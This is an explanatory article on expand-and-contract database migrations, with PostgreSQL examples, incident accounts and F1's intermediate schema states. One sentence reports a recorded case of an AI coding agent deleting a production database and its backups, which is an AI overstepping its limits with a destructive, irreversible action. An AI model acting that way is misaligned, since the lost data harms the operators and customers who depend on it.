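# Expand-and-contract database migrations: splitting a risky change into steps that can be undone

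## What is a database migration, and why can it break a running service?

A database migration is a scripted change to a database's structure, its data, or both. Online services keep their lasting records, such as accounts, orders and messages, in databases, and when a service's programs change, the database usually has to change too. Teams often run migrations while customers are using the service. Most go unnoticed, but a few take the service down or destroy records. The command that causes the damage often contains no error, so the database runs it correctly and reports success.

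### Tables, schemas and migrations

A relational database keeps its data in tables. A table of customers has one row for each customer and one column for each kind of fact, such as `id`, `name` and `phone`. An index is a look-up structure that lets the database find the row with a given phone number without reading the whole table. A constraint is a rule that every row must satisfy, for example that `name` may never be empty or that no two customers may share an `id`. A foreign key is a constraint that links tables, for example by requiring each row in a table of orders to refer to an existing customer. The definitions of these tables, columns, indexes and constraints make up the schema.

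Programs work on the database by sending it commands in a language called SQL. `SELECT` reads rows, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes them and `DELETE` removes them, all without changing the schema. Structural changes are mostly made with `ALTER TABLE`, which can add, remove or rename a column, change its type, or add and remove constraints. *Modifying Tables*, a chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, treats altering a table's structure as conceptually distinct from altering its data. This useful distinction is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. `ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile` leaves every stored value unchanged but can bring down every program that reads phone numbers. `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone` also changes the structure in one line, and it deletes the phone numbers.

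Engineers usually write such commands into a migration, a versioned script, rather than typing them into a live database by hand, so that every copy of the database goes through the same changes in the same order. Many migrations have two halves. In the examples in *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, GitLab's guide for engineers who work on its code-hosting product, a method named `up` makes the change and a method named `down` reverses as much of it as it can.

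### Two program versions, one database

A sizable service runs many identical copies, or instances, of its program. To release a new version without shutting the service down, operators use a rolling deployment, in which they replace the instances a few at a time. Old and new versions run together until the last old instance stops. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines, does this by default. Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* describes one other strategy, which causes downtime because it stops all the old instances before starting any new ones. During a rolling deployment, both versions of the program send queries to the same database.

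Suppose the new version expects the `phone` column under its new name, `mobile`. If the migration runs before the deployment, every old instance fails on any query that mentions `phone`. If the deployment comes first, the new instances fail on `mobile` until the migration has run. Taylor Barnett of the database company PlanetScale argues in *Backward compatible database changes* that nobody can deploy code and a schema change together as one indivisible step, so whichever depends on the other will produce errors until the other catches up. On a large table this may take a long time, since by Barnett's account a migration can grow from 30 seconds to several hours or more than a day.

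Hodgson (2023), in *Expand/Contract*, describes the same problem on a blogging platform that wants posts for paying members only. Its developers replace a yes-or-no column, `is_published`, with a column `pub_state` that can hold three values. Software written for either schema breaks on the other. The team could stop everything, change both the software and the schema, and start again, and Hodgson thinks a team that can do this should consider it. Many can't, because the service would be down until the data is converted, or because mobile apps or other companies' programs depend on the old form of the data and the team can't update them all at once.

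Rolling back to the old program version doesn't fix the problem. Kubernetes can restore the previous version with a single command, but that command doesn't change the database. After a column rename, rolling back makes the problem worse, because every instance then queries a column that no longer exists.

A program's dependence on a column can be hard to see. On August 5, 2025, engineers at the code-hosting service GitHub dropped a column from a table behind pull requests, the proposals through which developers submit code. No code used the column directly anymore. But GitHub (2025) reported that its ORM, the library that translates between table rows and the objects in a program, still included the column in some queries, and errors peaked at about 4% of all web and API traffic. On August 27 the same thing happened with a table behind Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. This time 36%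 of Copilot requests failed on average and 77% at the peak, and GitHub temporarily blocked all column drops. On its status page, GitHub (2025) attributed the August 27 failure to a stale schema cache. GitLab explains how such a cache causes failures: the ORM it uses reads the list of columns when a process starts and keeps using that list, including columns that no code refers to. Searching the source code would therefore not have revealed the problem.

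### The queue behind a waiting change

In *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue*, Andrew Farries (2024), of the database company Xata, divides migrations that break services into those that are incompatible with the programs that use the database and those that lock part of the database for too long. Farries suspects that the locking problem is less widely understood.

A lock is a claim that an operation holds on a table to keep other operations from interfering with it. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* describes eight strengths of table lock. A plain `SELECT` takes the weakest, which any number of readers can hold at once. Many forms of `ALTER TABLE` take the strongest, which conflicts with all the others. Such a change has to wait for every query already running on the table to finish, and while it runs, no other query can even read the table.

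A migration can block other queries even while it is waiting for a lock. PostgreSQL queues lock requests, and a new request must wait behind any earlier request it conflicts with, even one that has not been granted. Suppose an analyst starts a report that reads the `customers` table for 30 seconds, and shortly afterwards a migration tries to add a column. Adding the column takes only milliseconds, but the migration must wait for the report to finish, and later queries on the table must wait behind the migration.

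| Second | What happens | Effect on the `customers` table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The report starts and takes a weak lock | Other queries run as usual |
| 5 | `ALTER TABLE` requests the strongest lock and has to wait for the report | New queries now have to queue |
| 6 | A customer opens an account page, which needs one row | The query waits behind `ALTER TABLE`, though it could have run beside the report |
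| 7–29 | More customers arrive; some requests time out | No new query gets through |
| 30 | The report ends; `ALTER TABLE` gets its lock, adds the column and finishes | The table is locked for a few milliseconds |
| Just after 30 | The waiting queries run | Service returns to normal |

The table was out of use for 25 seconds, although the change itself took almost no time. Neither the report nor the migration would have caused trouble alone, so a test on an idle copy of the database would not have shown the problem. The payments company GoCardless had a similar experience in January 2015, which Sinjakli describes in *Zero-downtime Postgres migrations*. A planned migration made requests to the company's API time out for around 15 seconds. The team had expected no long lock because the migration added foreign keys to empty tables that no live code used. When they ran it again on a backup from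 the same day, it finished in a few hundred milliseconds. The timeouts happened because adding a foreign key also locked the table it pointed to. Some of those tables were among the busiest in the system, and a slow read happened to be running on one of them.

Adding a foreign key in PostgreSQL now takes a weaker lock that allows plain reads, according to the version 18 reference page *ALTER TABLE*, so it would take a slow write rather than a slow read to cause the same pile-up. But `ALTER TABLE` still takes the strongest lock unless the page states an exception. CERN's slides, *Anatomy of Table Level Locks in PostgreSQL*, show the same kind of pile-up, with 30 single-row look-ups stuck behind one waiting `ALTER TABLE`. Engineers can limit the damage with a setting that cancels the change if it waits more than a second or two for its lock.

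Some changes also hold the lock for a long time once they get it. Changing a column's type normally makes PostgreSQL rewrite the whole table and its indexes, which can be slow and temporarily need up to double the disk space. Adding a column with a constant default value is very fast even on a large table, because PostgreSQL stores the default once and does not touch the rows. A migration can also disrupt a service by adding load to the database. GitHub (2026) reported that on May 4, 2026, a routine migration on a large table had been running for several hours without trouble when traffic rose towards its weekly peak. The migration and the traffic together used up the available database connections, and the disruption lasted a little over an hour.

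### A dropped column takes its data with it

A migration can also lose data, which is a different sort of harm from a lock queue that clears or a program that engineers can correct. PostgreSQL's manual says of the command that removes a column, "Whatever data was in the column disappears." The values are no longer available through SQL, although PostgreSQL only marks the column as invisible and reclaims the space gradually as later updates rewrite the rows. Because the command does so little work, it removes a column with ten years of phone numbers about as quickly as an empty one.

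The `down` half of a migration can restore the schema without restoring the data. In GitLab's example, `up` removes a column that records when a user's details last changed, and `down` adds a column with the same name and type. PostgreSQL fills a new column with its default value, or with nulls (the marker for "no value") if it has none, so the restored column is blank in every row. GitLab calls dropping a column a destructive operation that engineers cannot easily roll back.

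PostgreSQL refuses to drop a column if something outside the table depends on it, such as a foreign key in another table, unless the command includes `CASCADE`, which also removes the dependent objects. This safeguard covers only dependencies inside the database. PostgreSQL doesn't track which programs read a column, so it would not have blocked either of GitHub's drops.

### What a transaction can undo

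Databases can undo changes made in a transaction, which is a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. `BEGIN` opens the transaction, `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` discards them. The SQL standard, as quoted in CrateDB's *SQL Transactions*, extends this guarantee to schemas as well as data, and PostgreSQL can run almost all structural commands inside a transaction. An engineer who drops the wrong column in a PostgreSQL transaction can recover it, with all its data, by rolling back before committing.

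`ROLLBACK` cannot undo a transaction once it has committed. PostgreSQL wraps any command sent without `BEGIN` in its own transaction, according to course material from Aalto University, so a `DROP COLUMN` sent by itself is permanent as soon as it succeeds.

A team cannot keep the transaction open until it is clear that the change was a good one, because PostgreSQL normally holds a lock until the transaction ends. Citus Data's *PostgreSQL rocks, except when it blocks* (2018) shows one session adding a column without committing, which makes a simple read from a second session hang until the first one commits. Even a transaction that has only read a row is a hazard if left open. Sinjakli warns of a developer who opens one on the live database, looks up a single record and leaves to make a cup of tea. If a colleague deploys a schema change to that table in the meantime, the service goes down.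 Other sessions also cannot see uncommitted work, as PostgreSQL's *Transactions* points out, so no live program can try out the new structure before the commit. Evidence that the change was a mistake therefore tends to appear only after the commit, when the transaction can no longer be rolled back.

After that, the data can be recovered only from a copy kept elsewhere. On January 24, 2024, engineers at Linear, which makes project-tracking software, ran a migration to clear test data from two new tables. They used `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, with `CASCADE`, which also empties every table that has a foreign key to it. Lallo (2024), in *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024*, reports that this deleted live data for comments, notifications, issue descriptions and more. Several engineers had reviewed the migration, and the team had tested it locally. It finished at 07:20 UTC,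 but nobody noticed a problem for about half an hour because caches kept serving copies of the deleted records.

The team restored a backup from 04:47, which brought back the deleted tables but removed everything customers had done in the five hours since. Luckily, Linear's software keeps its own log of every change, and the engineers replayed it to recover over 99% of the missing work within 36 hours. They could not reapply 4,136 logged changes. The database also had a feature for restoring its state at a chosen moment, which would have lost far less work, but the team had never tested it and didn't consider using it.

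To avoid this position, engineers split a risky change into steps: they add the new structure beside the old one, move data and programs across, and remove the old structure last. They can then undo the change during most of the process. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, can now change live databases too. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records a case in which Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a production database and its backups. The access these agents have raises the question of whether their operators could require them to plan in such steps too.

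## How does expand, migrate and contract split one change into steps?

The expand-and-contract method splits a breaking change into an addition and a later removal. Its three phases are expand (adding the new structure), migrate (moving data and programs to it) and contract (removing the old structure). Published guides divide these phases into four to seven steps, but the work is much the same in all of them.

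Suppose a company keeps full names such as "Ada Lovelace" in the `name` column of a `customers` table with 40 million rows, and wants to replace that column with separate `first_name` and `last_name` columns. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) divides nearly the same change into six phases on SQL Server, Microsoft's own database system. *Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes*, a general guide from the database software maker Prisma, has seven steps and uses splitting names as an example. The seven steps below assume PostgreSQL, a required `name` column, and customer ids that run from 1 to 40 million without gaps.

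### Steps 1 and 2: add the columns, then write to both

Step 1 is a single structural command, with a two-second limit on its wait for a lock.

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN first_name text,
  ADD COLUMN last_name  text;
```

Both columns are nullable, so a row may leave them empty. If they were required, all 40 million existing rows would need values, and so would every row the running program adds. The program doesn't fill these columns, but because they are nullable, it can keep reading and writing `name` as before.

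Step 2 deploys a version of the program whose forms ask for the two names separately. It saves them in the new columns and joins them to keep `name` up to date:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET first_name = 'Ada', last_name = 'Lovelace',
    name = 'Ada Lovelace'
WHERE id = 42;
```

This is a dual write, which sends every change to both the old and the new structure. Here one command updates all three columns, so PostgreSQL applies all of the changes or none of them. The program still reads only `name`, so a mistake in the new columns doesn't affect customers yet.

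Dual-write code is easy to get slightly wrong, and a mistake in the old column affects every part of the service that still reads it. In Microsoft's sample code, the program builds `Name` from the first and last names it already holds before replacing them with the new ones. After an edit, `Name` would still contain the customer's previous name, so the parts of the service that read it would not show the change.

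Some teams leave the copying to a trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically whenever a row changes. Microsoft prefers application code, where the logic is visible and easier to remove later, and reserves triggers for tables that several applications write to directly. Ambler and Sadalage use triggers in their main example in *Refactoring Databases* (2006) because they have such shared databases in mind. They assume that some applications will use the old column and others the new one, and that none should have to handle both.

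A trigger also keeps the columns consistent during the rolling deployment in step 2, when old and new instances run side by side. A new instance might save a customer as Ada Lovelace in all three columns, and an old instance might then change only `name` to "Ada King". A trigger would fire on both writes. Without one, the row stays inconsistent until somebody edits it again or a check finds it.

### Step 3: fill in 40 million existing rows

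The new columns are still empty for every customer who hasn't changed anything since step 2. A backfill, which fills the new structure with data from before the dual writes began, deals with them in batches. This is the first one:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET first_name = split_part(name, ' ', 1),
    last_name  = substr(name, strpos(name || ' ', ' ') + 1)
WHERE id BETWEEN 1 AND 5000
  AND first_name IS NULL;
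```

The backfill splits each name at the first space. The text before the space becomes the first name and the rest becomes the last name. It works in batches of 5,000 rows, so the first batch covers ids 1 to 5,000, the next covers 5,001 to 10,000, and so on. At two batches per second, 40 million rows take 8,000 batches and 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

That rate holds only if the database can finish each batch in half a second while also serving customers. At one batch every two seconds, the same job takes nearly four and a half hours. The system in GitLab's *Batched background migrations* adjusts the batch size according to how efficiently recent jobs ran, which GitLab admits makes it hard to predict when a backfill will finish. *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days* recommends letting engineers change the speed while the job is running, and trying the job first on a small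 part of the data to catch mistakes early.

A single `UPDATE` for the whole table would be simpler to write, but it would lock each row it changed until the whole command finished. A customer whose row was changed early could be unable to save a new address until the last row was done. An error near the end would undo all the changes. Microsoft adds that a very large update swells the transaction log, the record of changes that a database uses to recover from a crash.

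Each batch must be safe to repeat, because one will eventually run twice. A worker may commit its 5,000 rows and crash before recording that it finished, and the scheduler will then start the batch again. GitLab therefore requires these jobs to be idempotent, meaning a second run leaves the data as the first left it.

In the example, the condition `first_name IS NULL` makes the batch skip rows that already have a first name. Prisma's guide mentions a customer called Juan Carlos Ferdinand Garcia, whose name a simple script may well split in the wrong place. The batch above would store "Juan" and "Carlos Ferdinand Garcia". If he corrected his entry to "Juan Carlos" and "Ferdinand Garcia", running the batch again without the condition would overwrite his correction.

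How a script finds the remaining rows also matters. Microsoft's sample loop takes 1,000 rows at a time whose new columns are null, and stops when it finds none. If a row has no `Name`, splitting it yields null again, so the loop keeps selecting that row and never ends. Working through ranges of ids avoids this.

#### Why dual writes have to come first

If the backfill starts while the program still writes only to `name`, the new columns can end up with outdated values. For example, the script reaches a customer called Ada Byron at minute 10 and fills in "Ada" and "Byron". At minute 40 she changes her name to Ada Lovelace, and the program updates only `name`, so her `last_name` is now wrong. Running the backfill again won't help, because it skips rows that already have a first name. Her old name will reappear when the program starts reading the new columns.

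This can't happen if every instance is already writing to both the old and new columns. If a customer's name hasn't changed since then, the backfill copies the current value, and if it has, the dual write has already filled the new columns. The script should therefore start only after the last old instance has stopped.

Prisma allows the reverse order in some cases but doesn't say which. The reverse order would be harmless for records that no longer change, such as closed accounts. For live data, the team would need a way to find and redo every row that changed during the backfill.

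### Steps 4 and 5: compare, then move the reads

Step 4 joins the two new columns and counts the rows where the result differs from `name`:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM customers
WHERE concat_ws(' ', first_name, nullif(last_name, ''))
      IS DISTINCT FROM name;
```

The count includes rows that the backfill missed, rows where forgotten code still writes only `name`, and rows for customers like Ada King whose details an old instance changed during the rollout. As long as the service reads only `name`, engineers can treat that column as correct, clear the new columns in the mismatched rows, rerun the backfill on them and repeat the count.

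A count of zero shows that the split lost no text, but not that it divided every name correctly. "Juan" and "Carlos Ferdinand Garcia" rejoin to match the original even if his first name is "Juan Carlos". No query can tell where his first name ends, because the old column never held that information. Someone has to check a sample of the difficult names. Prisma's guide also suggests considering whether the system needs new information to convert some records, which for names probably means asking the customers.

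Engineers can also compare the old and new structures in live traffic using parallel run, a technique Hodgson mentions in which the program reads both structures for each request and checks that the results agree. This tests the new reading code as well as the stored values, so it could reveal a page that drops middle names even though the table is correct. Engineers also need to test speed, since a search by surname on 40 million rows will be slow until `last_name` has its own index. Barnett calls this the last time to confirm that the data is complete and correct before customers depend on it.

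In step 5 the program starts to read the new columns:

```sql
SELECT id, first_name, last_name
FROM customers
WHERE id = 42;
```

It still writes to all three, so `name` stays current and the team can go back to it. In Prisma's playground equipment example, the program looks up two settings stored outside its code. One lists the tables to write to, and the other names the table to read from. Changing the second setting moves reads to the new table, and changing it back returns them to the old one, without a new deployment either way. However, the old structure has no place for information that exists only in the new one, such as the boundary Juan Carlos corrected in his name.

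Besides the company's own program, reports, exports, scheduled jobs and private scripts may use `name`. Microsoft suggests searching recent queries and logs for the old column, but warns that no single source is complete.

### Steps 6 and 7: stop writing the old column, then drop it

Step 6 removes the dual write, so that the program saves only `first_name` and `last_name`. Before that, `name` has to stop being a required column:

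```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN name DROP NOT NULL;
```

Microsoft's article originally left this out. A reader, Martin Soles, pointed out in a comment that a required `Name` column could make the database reject new rows as soon as the program stopped filling it. The author, Jerry Nixon, agreed and thought it cleaner to let the column be empty than to give it a default value, since a default could hide the forgotten programs the team is trying to find.

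From then on `name` is out of date. The column stays in place for a while anyway, in case a report or a partner's program turns out to need it. Barnett waits a few days in an example about a small table. That's too short if the company runs a report once a month, and a sensible wait covers at least one full cycle of every scheduled job. Then comes step 7:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN name;
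```

Guides disagree about whether to find a column's last users by breaking their access before deleting it. Microsoft advises against revoking read permission as a test, because any reader the team has missed will then suffer an outage. Barnett suggests optionally renaming the column just before deletion, so that a forgotten program gets an error but no data is lost. The two are compatible if the team renames the column as the last step before deletion, after searching the logs. Renaming the column breaks the same programs as dropping it would, but the team can fix them by changing the name back.

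| Step | What can fail | How engineers undo it | Evidence that permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add nullable columns | The command waits for its lock and holds up other queries | Drop the two empty columns | The columns exist in every production database, and error rates are normal |
| 2. Write to both | Some code still writes only `name`, or writes a wrong value | Go back to the old program version, and redo the new columns before the next attempt | The last old instance has stopped, and newly saved rows agree |
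| 3. Backfill | The extra load slows the service, or the script splits names badly | Stop the script and redo the affected rows from `name` | No row has an empty `first_name` |
| 4. Compare | The check passes names that join up correctly but have the split in the wrong place | Nothing to undo, since the query only reads | No mismatches, a sample of hard names looks right, and test queries are fast |
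| 5. Read from the new columns | Pages show wrong names or load slowly | Switch reads back to `name`, which is still current | Every instance reads the new columns, and logs show no other reader of `name` |
| 6. Stop writing `name` | Sign-ups fail because `name` is still required, or a forgotten report shows old names | Resume dual writes and refill `name` from the two parts | Nothing has used `name` for a full cycle of scheduled jobs |
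| 7. Drop `name` | A forgotten program breaks | Restore the values from a backup or another copy | |

### What a reviewer has to judge

The same change also fits into one migration:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN first_name text,
  ADD COLUMN last_name  text;
UPDATE customers
SET first_name = split_part(name, ' ', 1),
    last_name  = substr(name, strpos(name || ' ', ' ') + 1);
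ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN name;
COMMIT;
```

This migration is short and would pass a test on a developer's laptop. A reviewer has to decide whether the split works on 40 million real names, whether every program will have stopped using `name` by the time the migration runs, and how long the service can operate without access to its `customers` table. PostgreSQL would hold its strongest lock on that table from the first `ALTER TABLE` to the `COMMIT`. The reviewer has to judge all this by reading the code, because the migration will have dropped the column before there is any evidence from live data.

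Splitting the change into seven steps gives the reviewer less to check at a time and more evidence to use. Step 1 adds two nullable columns, and the only real worry is the lock. Step 2 changes the code that saves customers and includes tests that the three columns agree. Step 3 comes with a script and the result of a trial on some of the rows. Step 4 produces a mismatch count and a list of awkward names, which the reviewer of step 5 can use along with timings for the new queries. Step 6 mostly deletes code and should come with a list of everything that still reads `name`. Step 7 is a single destructive line, accompanied by a log showing whether anything has accessed the column lately.

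Small steps also make faults easier to trace. Ambler and Sadalage advise making one small refactoring at a time because a bug will then probably be in the part of the schema the team has just changed. *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (2015) gives a similar reason for a gradual move at Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's engineers moved merchant data from two older structures to a new one, using double writes to keep the old and new data consistent. They wanted to watch each small change in production, preferably before anything depended on it, and to recover easily from the mistakes they expected to make.

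A small migration can still be unsafe, like the one that deleted Linear's live data. A step is easier to judge when there is evidence from the previous step, which Linear's reviewers didn't have.

The obvious drawback is the time it takes. Hodgson estimates that a practised team that can deploy at any time can complete the whole process in an hour or two, while a team that releases every two weeks needs a month or two. For the 40-million-row table, the backfill alone would take up most of the shorter estimate. Hodgson has also seen several teams struggle to finish, because they get the benefit once the reads move and then don't find time for the clean-up. They are left with two copies of the data and the code that keeps them in sync.

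Ambler and Sadalage deal with this by setting a removal date for the old column and its triggers from the start. Agile Data's *Database Refactoring* also has engineers write the removal script at the same time as the addition and keep it in a separate log until the transition is over. The wait can be long when many teams share a database. In Agile Data's example, from 2023, the removal date is in 2027.

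### Where the pattern came from

Agile Data traces the overlap between old and new schemas to Pramod Sadalage and Peter Schuh, who in 2002 promoted a "deprecation period" during which other teams could adapt their programs. Their conference tutorial, *The Agile Database* (Sadalage and Schuh, 2002), covered making databases easier to change, including those in production. *Evolutionary Database Design*, by Fowler and Sadalage, distinguishes adding a column, which usually leaves existing code working, from what it calls destructive changes, which need more care. The pattern depends on this distinction. But Fowler and Sadalage still took the application offline to change a production database, and had only "some ideas" for a service that runs around the clock. By 2006 Ambler and Sadalage had made the overlap, now called a "transition period", a standard part of their process. They expected it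 to last several quarters or even years where many applications share a database.

The name "parallel change" comes from ordinary programming. Kerievsky (2010), in *The Limited Red Society*, demonstrated it as a way to shorten the time that code spends "red", when it doesn't compile or fails its tests. Programmers build the new version beside the old one, then gradually switch the code that uses the old version to the new one. Santos, Consolaro and Di Gioia, in *Agile Technical Practices Distilled*, credit Kerievsky with the original idea. That is too generous if it includes databases, where the transition period was already eight years old. Even for program code, a developer's notes on the talk, also titled *The Limited Red Society* (2010), mention a similar approach in a November 2008 talk by Kent Beck.

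According to those notes, someone in Kerievsky's audience objected that small steps often take much longer than one leap. Kerievsky replied that the choice depends on the risk, and a low-risk change may be fine in one go. In a 2014 blog post, Danilo Sato described parallel change as three phases: expand, migrate and contract. Gueorguiev Garcia (2018), in *Codurance Talks*, listed Sato's post as reading for a podcast on the subject.

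### When two steps are enough

Prisma's current instructions for its own software, *Expand-and-contract migrations*, are much shorter than its general guide. In the example, a blog replaces its `published` column, which holds yes or no, with a `status` column that has four possible values. In one transaction, the first migration adds `status` with the default "Draft" and backfills it, setting it to "Published" for every post that is already public. The same query runs before the backfill to find rows that need changing and afterwards to confirm that none remain. The team then moves its program to `status`, waits until nothing uses `published`, and drops the old column in a second migration.

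This works on the guide's three-row table, but on the `customers` table the transaction would hold the lock for adding the column until the backfill had finished. At the earlier rate of 10,000 rows per second, nobody could read a customer record for 67 minutes. One uninterrupted update might well be faster, but even five minutes would be an outage.

The short form also has no dual write. After the migration commits, old instances keep running until the deployment replaces them, and they still save only to `published`. If an author makes a post public in those minutes, `published` is set to yes but `status` stays at "Draft". The check misses this because it ran earlier. The post disappears from the site once the program reads `status`, and after the second migration drops `published`, the database no longer shows that the post was ever public. Running the check again before the drop would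 find such posts, but it would also find posts that authors had deliberately returned to draft in the new version, and both kinds have the same values in the two columns.

Two steps are enough when the backfill finishes before anyone notices the lock and no program writes to the old column between the backfill and the end of the deployment. A small internal tool that can pause for a minute meets both conditions, as does a list of countries or tax rates that only engineers edit.

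The team still has to deploy the two migrations separately. Prisma's deployment command applies every pending migration, and the guide's sample output shows it adding `status`, filling it and dropping `published` in one run against a production database. Prisma notes that in practice teams deploy the first migration, move the program to `status`, and then deploy the second. If someone merges the second migration early, the command will drop `published` while the old program is still using it.

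## Why are the intermediate states safe?

Splitting a change into steps helps only if old and new versions can run together at every step without damaging the data. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) proves that this is possible for F1, the Google database that stored the data for AdWords, the company's advertising business. The paper defines database corruption, shows that the obvious one-step changes can cause it, and proves that certain sequences of smaller changes cannot.

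F1 consisted of hundreds of servers in datacentres around the world. A client could send SQL to any of them, and they all read and wrote the same key-value store, Spanner. Each server kept its own copy of the schema in memory and used it to translate SQL into key-value operations. Google had no reliable list of the servers running at a given moment, so it couldn't switch them all to a new schema at once. It also refused to lock even one column during a change, because AdWords downtime cost revenue. By contrast, *Evolving NoSQL Databases Without Downtime* (2015) mentions a Wikipedia update that blocked writes for 22 hours.

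### A deleted customer who still appears in searches

Suppose the `customers` table from the previous section is stored in F1, and engineers add an index on `last_name`. Server A has loaded the new schema, while server B still has the old one.

1. Server A inserts Ada Lovelace as customer 42. Its schema includes the index, so it also writes an index entry that links "Lovelace" to 42.
2. Server B deletes customer 42. Its schema has no such index, so it removes the row and leaves the entry behind.

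A query that reads only the index will return a customer who no longer exists. Each server acted correctly according to its own schema, and the stray entry remains after server B loads the new schema. Rae and colleagues blame the abrupt change, because servers on the new schema use the index as if every server were maintaining it, while servers on the old schema have no record of it.

### What counts as a consistent database

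Rae and colleagues write d ⊨ S to mean that the stored pairs d are consistent with the schema S. Their definition of consistency has seven conditions, and a database can violate them in two ways.

Orphan data, such as Ada's leftover index entry, is data that the schema does not allow. It includes a column value without a row, an entry for an index that the schema doesn't contain, and an index entry that points to a missing row. An integrity anomaly is missing data or a broken rule. It occurs when a row has no value in a required column, when an index in full use has no entry for some row, or when a row violates a constraint.

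A correctly written operation keeps the database consistent with the schema of the server that runs it. While two schemas are in use, it must also respect the other one. A change from S₁ to S₂ is therefore consistency-preserving if, for every d that is consistent with both schemas:

- any operation under S₁ leaves d consistent with S₂, and
- any operation under S₂ leaves d consistent with S₁.

The second condition is necessary even though S₁ is about to disappear, because old servers are still writing, and their operations are reliable only on data that fits their own schema. Suppose a new server inserts a row with a value in a new column, which the old schema does not allow. If an old server then deletes the row, it leaves that value behind, and the database is no longer consistent with the new schema either.

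It follows that no single-step change that adds or drops a table, column or index in full use is consistency-preserving, which is Claim 2 of the paper. Rae and colleagues prove this for additions with one insert by a server on the new schema, which writes a pair that the old schema forbids. Drops follow by symmetry. The claim means that some sequence of operations can cause corruption, so a one-step change may still go well if nobody writes to the table in the meantime.

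### Two states between absent and public

To avoid the corruption, F1 moves the index through two extra states between absent and public (in full use). The index is first delete-only, then write-only.

| State of the index | Insert a row | Update an indexed value | Delete a row | Search by the index | Index entries in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Adds no entry | Leaves entries alone | Leaves entries alone | No | Forbidden |
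| Delete-only | Adds no entry | Removes the old entry, adds none | Removes the entry | No | Allowed |
| Write-only | Adds an entry | Replaces the entry | Removes the entry | No | Allowed |
| Public | Adds an entry | Replaces the entry | Removes the entry | Yes | Required for every row |

An absent index must have no entries and a public index must have them, so the two states can't safely coexist. The intermediate states allow entries but don't require them. Jaffray (2026), in an essay also titled *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, describes these as invented states that mean nothing to the user and serve only to connect the other two.

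By Theorem 1, engineers can add or drop any table, column or index through a sequence of consistency-preserving changes and at most one reorganisation, a background job that fills in or deletes data. The proof's example is an index.

The first change takes the index from absent to delete-only. A server one version behind can't create or remove index entries, but there are none to remove, because servers in the delete-only state can't create them either.

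The second change makes the index write-only, and the servers that have loaded this change start to create entries. One of them inserts Ada's row and an entry for "Lovelace". A server one version behind is still in the delete-only state, so if it deletes Ada's row, it deletes her entry too. If it changes her surname to King, it removes the "Lovelace" entry but doesn't add one for "King". It also adds no entry when it inserts a new customer. The index therefore has gaps, but they do no harm because no server uses it for searches yet.

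Once every server has reached write-only, a backfill adds the missing index entries. F1's backfill job reads the table as it stood at the start of the change and divides the rows among many workers. A worker skips any row that a user's transaction has modified since the job began, because the server that handled the transaction has already updated the index. No new entries can go missing during the backfill, since every server now writes entries for the rows it inserts.

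The last change makes the index public. Servers that have loaded this change begin to use the index for searches. A server one version behind can't search by the index yet, but it adds an index entry for every customer it inserts, so searches on the other servers will find those customers.

Some changes need only one intermediate state. An optional column can go straight from delete-only to public, because its values may be missing. A constraint goes from absent to write-only to public. In the write-only state, servers enforce the constraint on new writes while a job checks the existing data.

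### What fails when a state is skipped

If engineers skip the delete-only state, some servers write index entries while others have no record of the index. This is why Ada's index entry remained after her row was deleted.

Skipping the write-only state causes the opposite problem. Suppose every server is in the delete-only state, a backfill has just completed the index, and engineers make the index public. Server B hasn't loaded the change when a customer, Grace Hopper, signs up through it, so it stores her row without an index entry. Server A, which has loaded the change, searches the index for "Hopper" and doesn't find her. The backfill has already finished, so nothing will add the missing entry.

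Even if the schema passes through every state in order, a slow transaction can in effect skip one. In an example from *Metadata Lock*, a page in PingCAP's manual for the distributed database TiDB, a transaction begins before the index exists and commits when the rest of the system has reached write-only. The transaction is then two versions behind, which PingCAP warns might make the data inconsistent. The proof covers only neighbouring versions, so each step has to wait until every server has completed the previous one.

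### Waiting for the slowest server

F1 requires every server to use either the newest schema or the one before it. Since Google can't check each server, it gives each one a lease on its schema, typically for several minutes. A server has to renew its lease by re-reading the current schema, and shuts down if it can't. Google writes no more than one new schema per lease period, so every working server has the current schema before Google writes the next one.

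The remaining risk is a write that started long ago and is still unfinished. Spanner can put a deadline on each write, and F1 uses this to block any write whose schema lease has expired. Rae and colleagues call this write fencing, and the proof depends on it. A typical change without a reorganisation takes 10 to 20 minutes, most of which is presumably waiting. Rae and colleagues limited F1 to two schema versions at a time because they decided that allowing more would make correctness much harder to reason about and bring little benefit.

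CockroachDB, a distributed database, uses the same method. Its 2015 design document, *online_schema_change*, calls the states `DELETE_ONLY`, `WRITE_ONLY` and `PUBLIC`. Taft, Sharif, Matei and colleagues (2020), in *CockroachDB*, say the database implements F1's solution, with the same limit of two successive versions. The design document is stricter than F1 because it doesn't let any column or index, even an optional column, jump between delete-only and public.

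CockroachDB can also shorten the wait. In its *table_descriptor_lease* design (2015), each server records its leases in a shared table and releases its lease on the old schema version as soon as it has finished using that version. The process running the change counts the remaining leases on the old version and continues when there are none. If a server dies, its lease delays the next step until it expires, which takes at most five minutes in the design. Without early release, a three-step change would take at least ten minutes.

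TiDB used to reject a transaction at commit if the schema had changed while it ran. Since version 6.5.0, the schema change by default waits for those transactions to finish. A forgotten open transaction can therefore delay the change, as in PostgreSQL, but PingCAP says ordinary reads and writes don't have to queue behind the waiting change.

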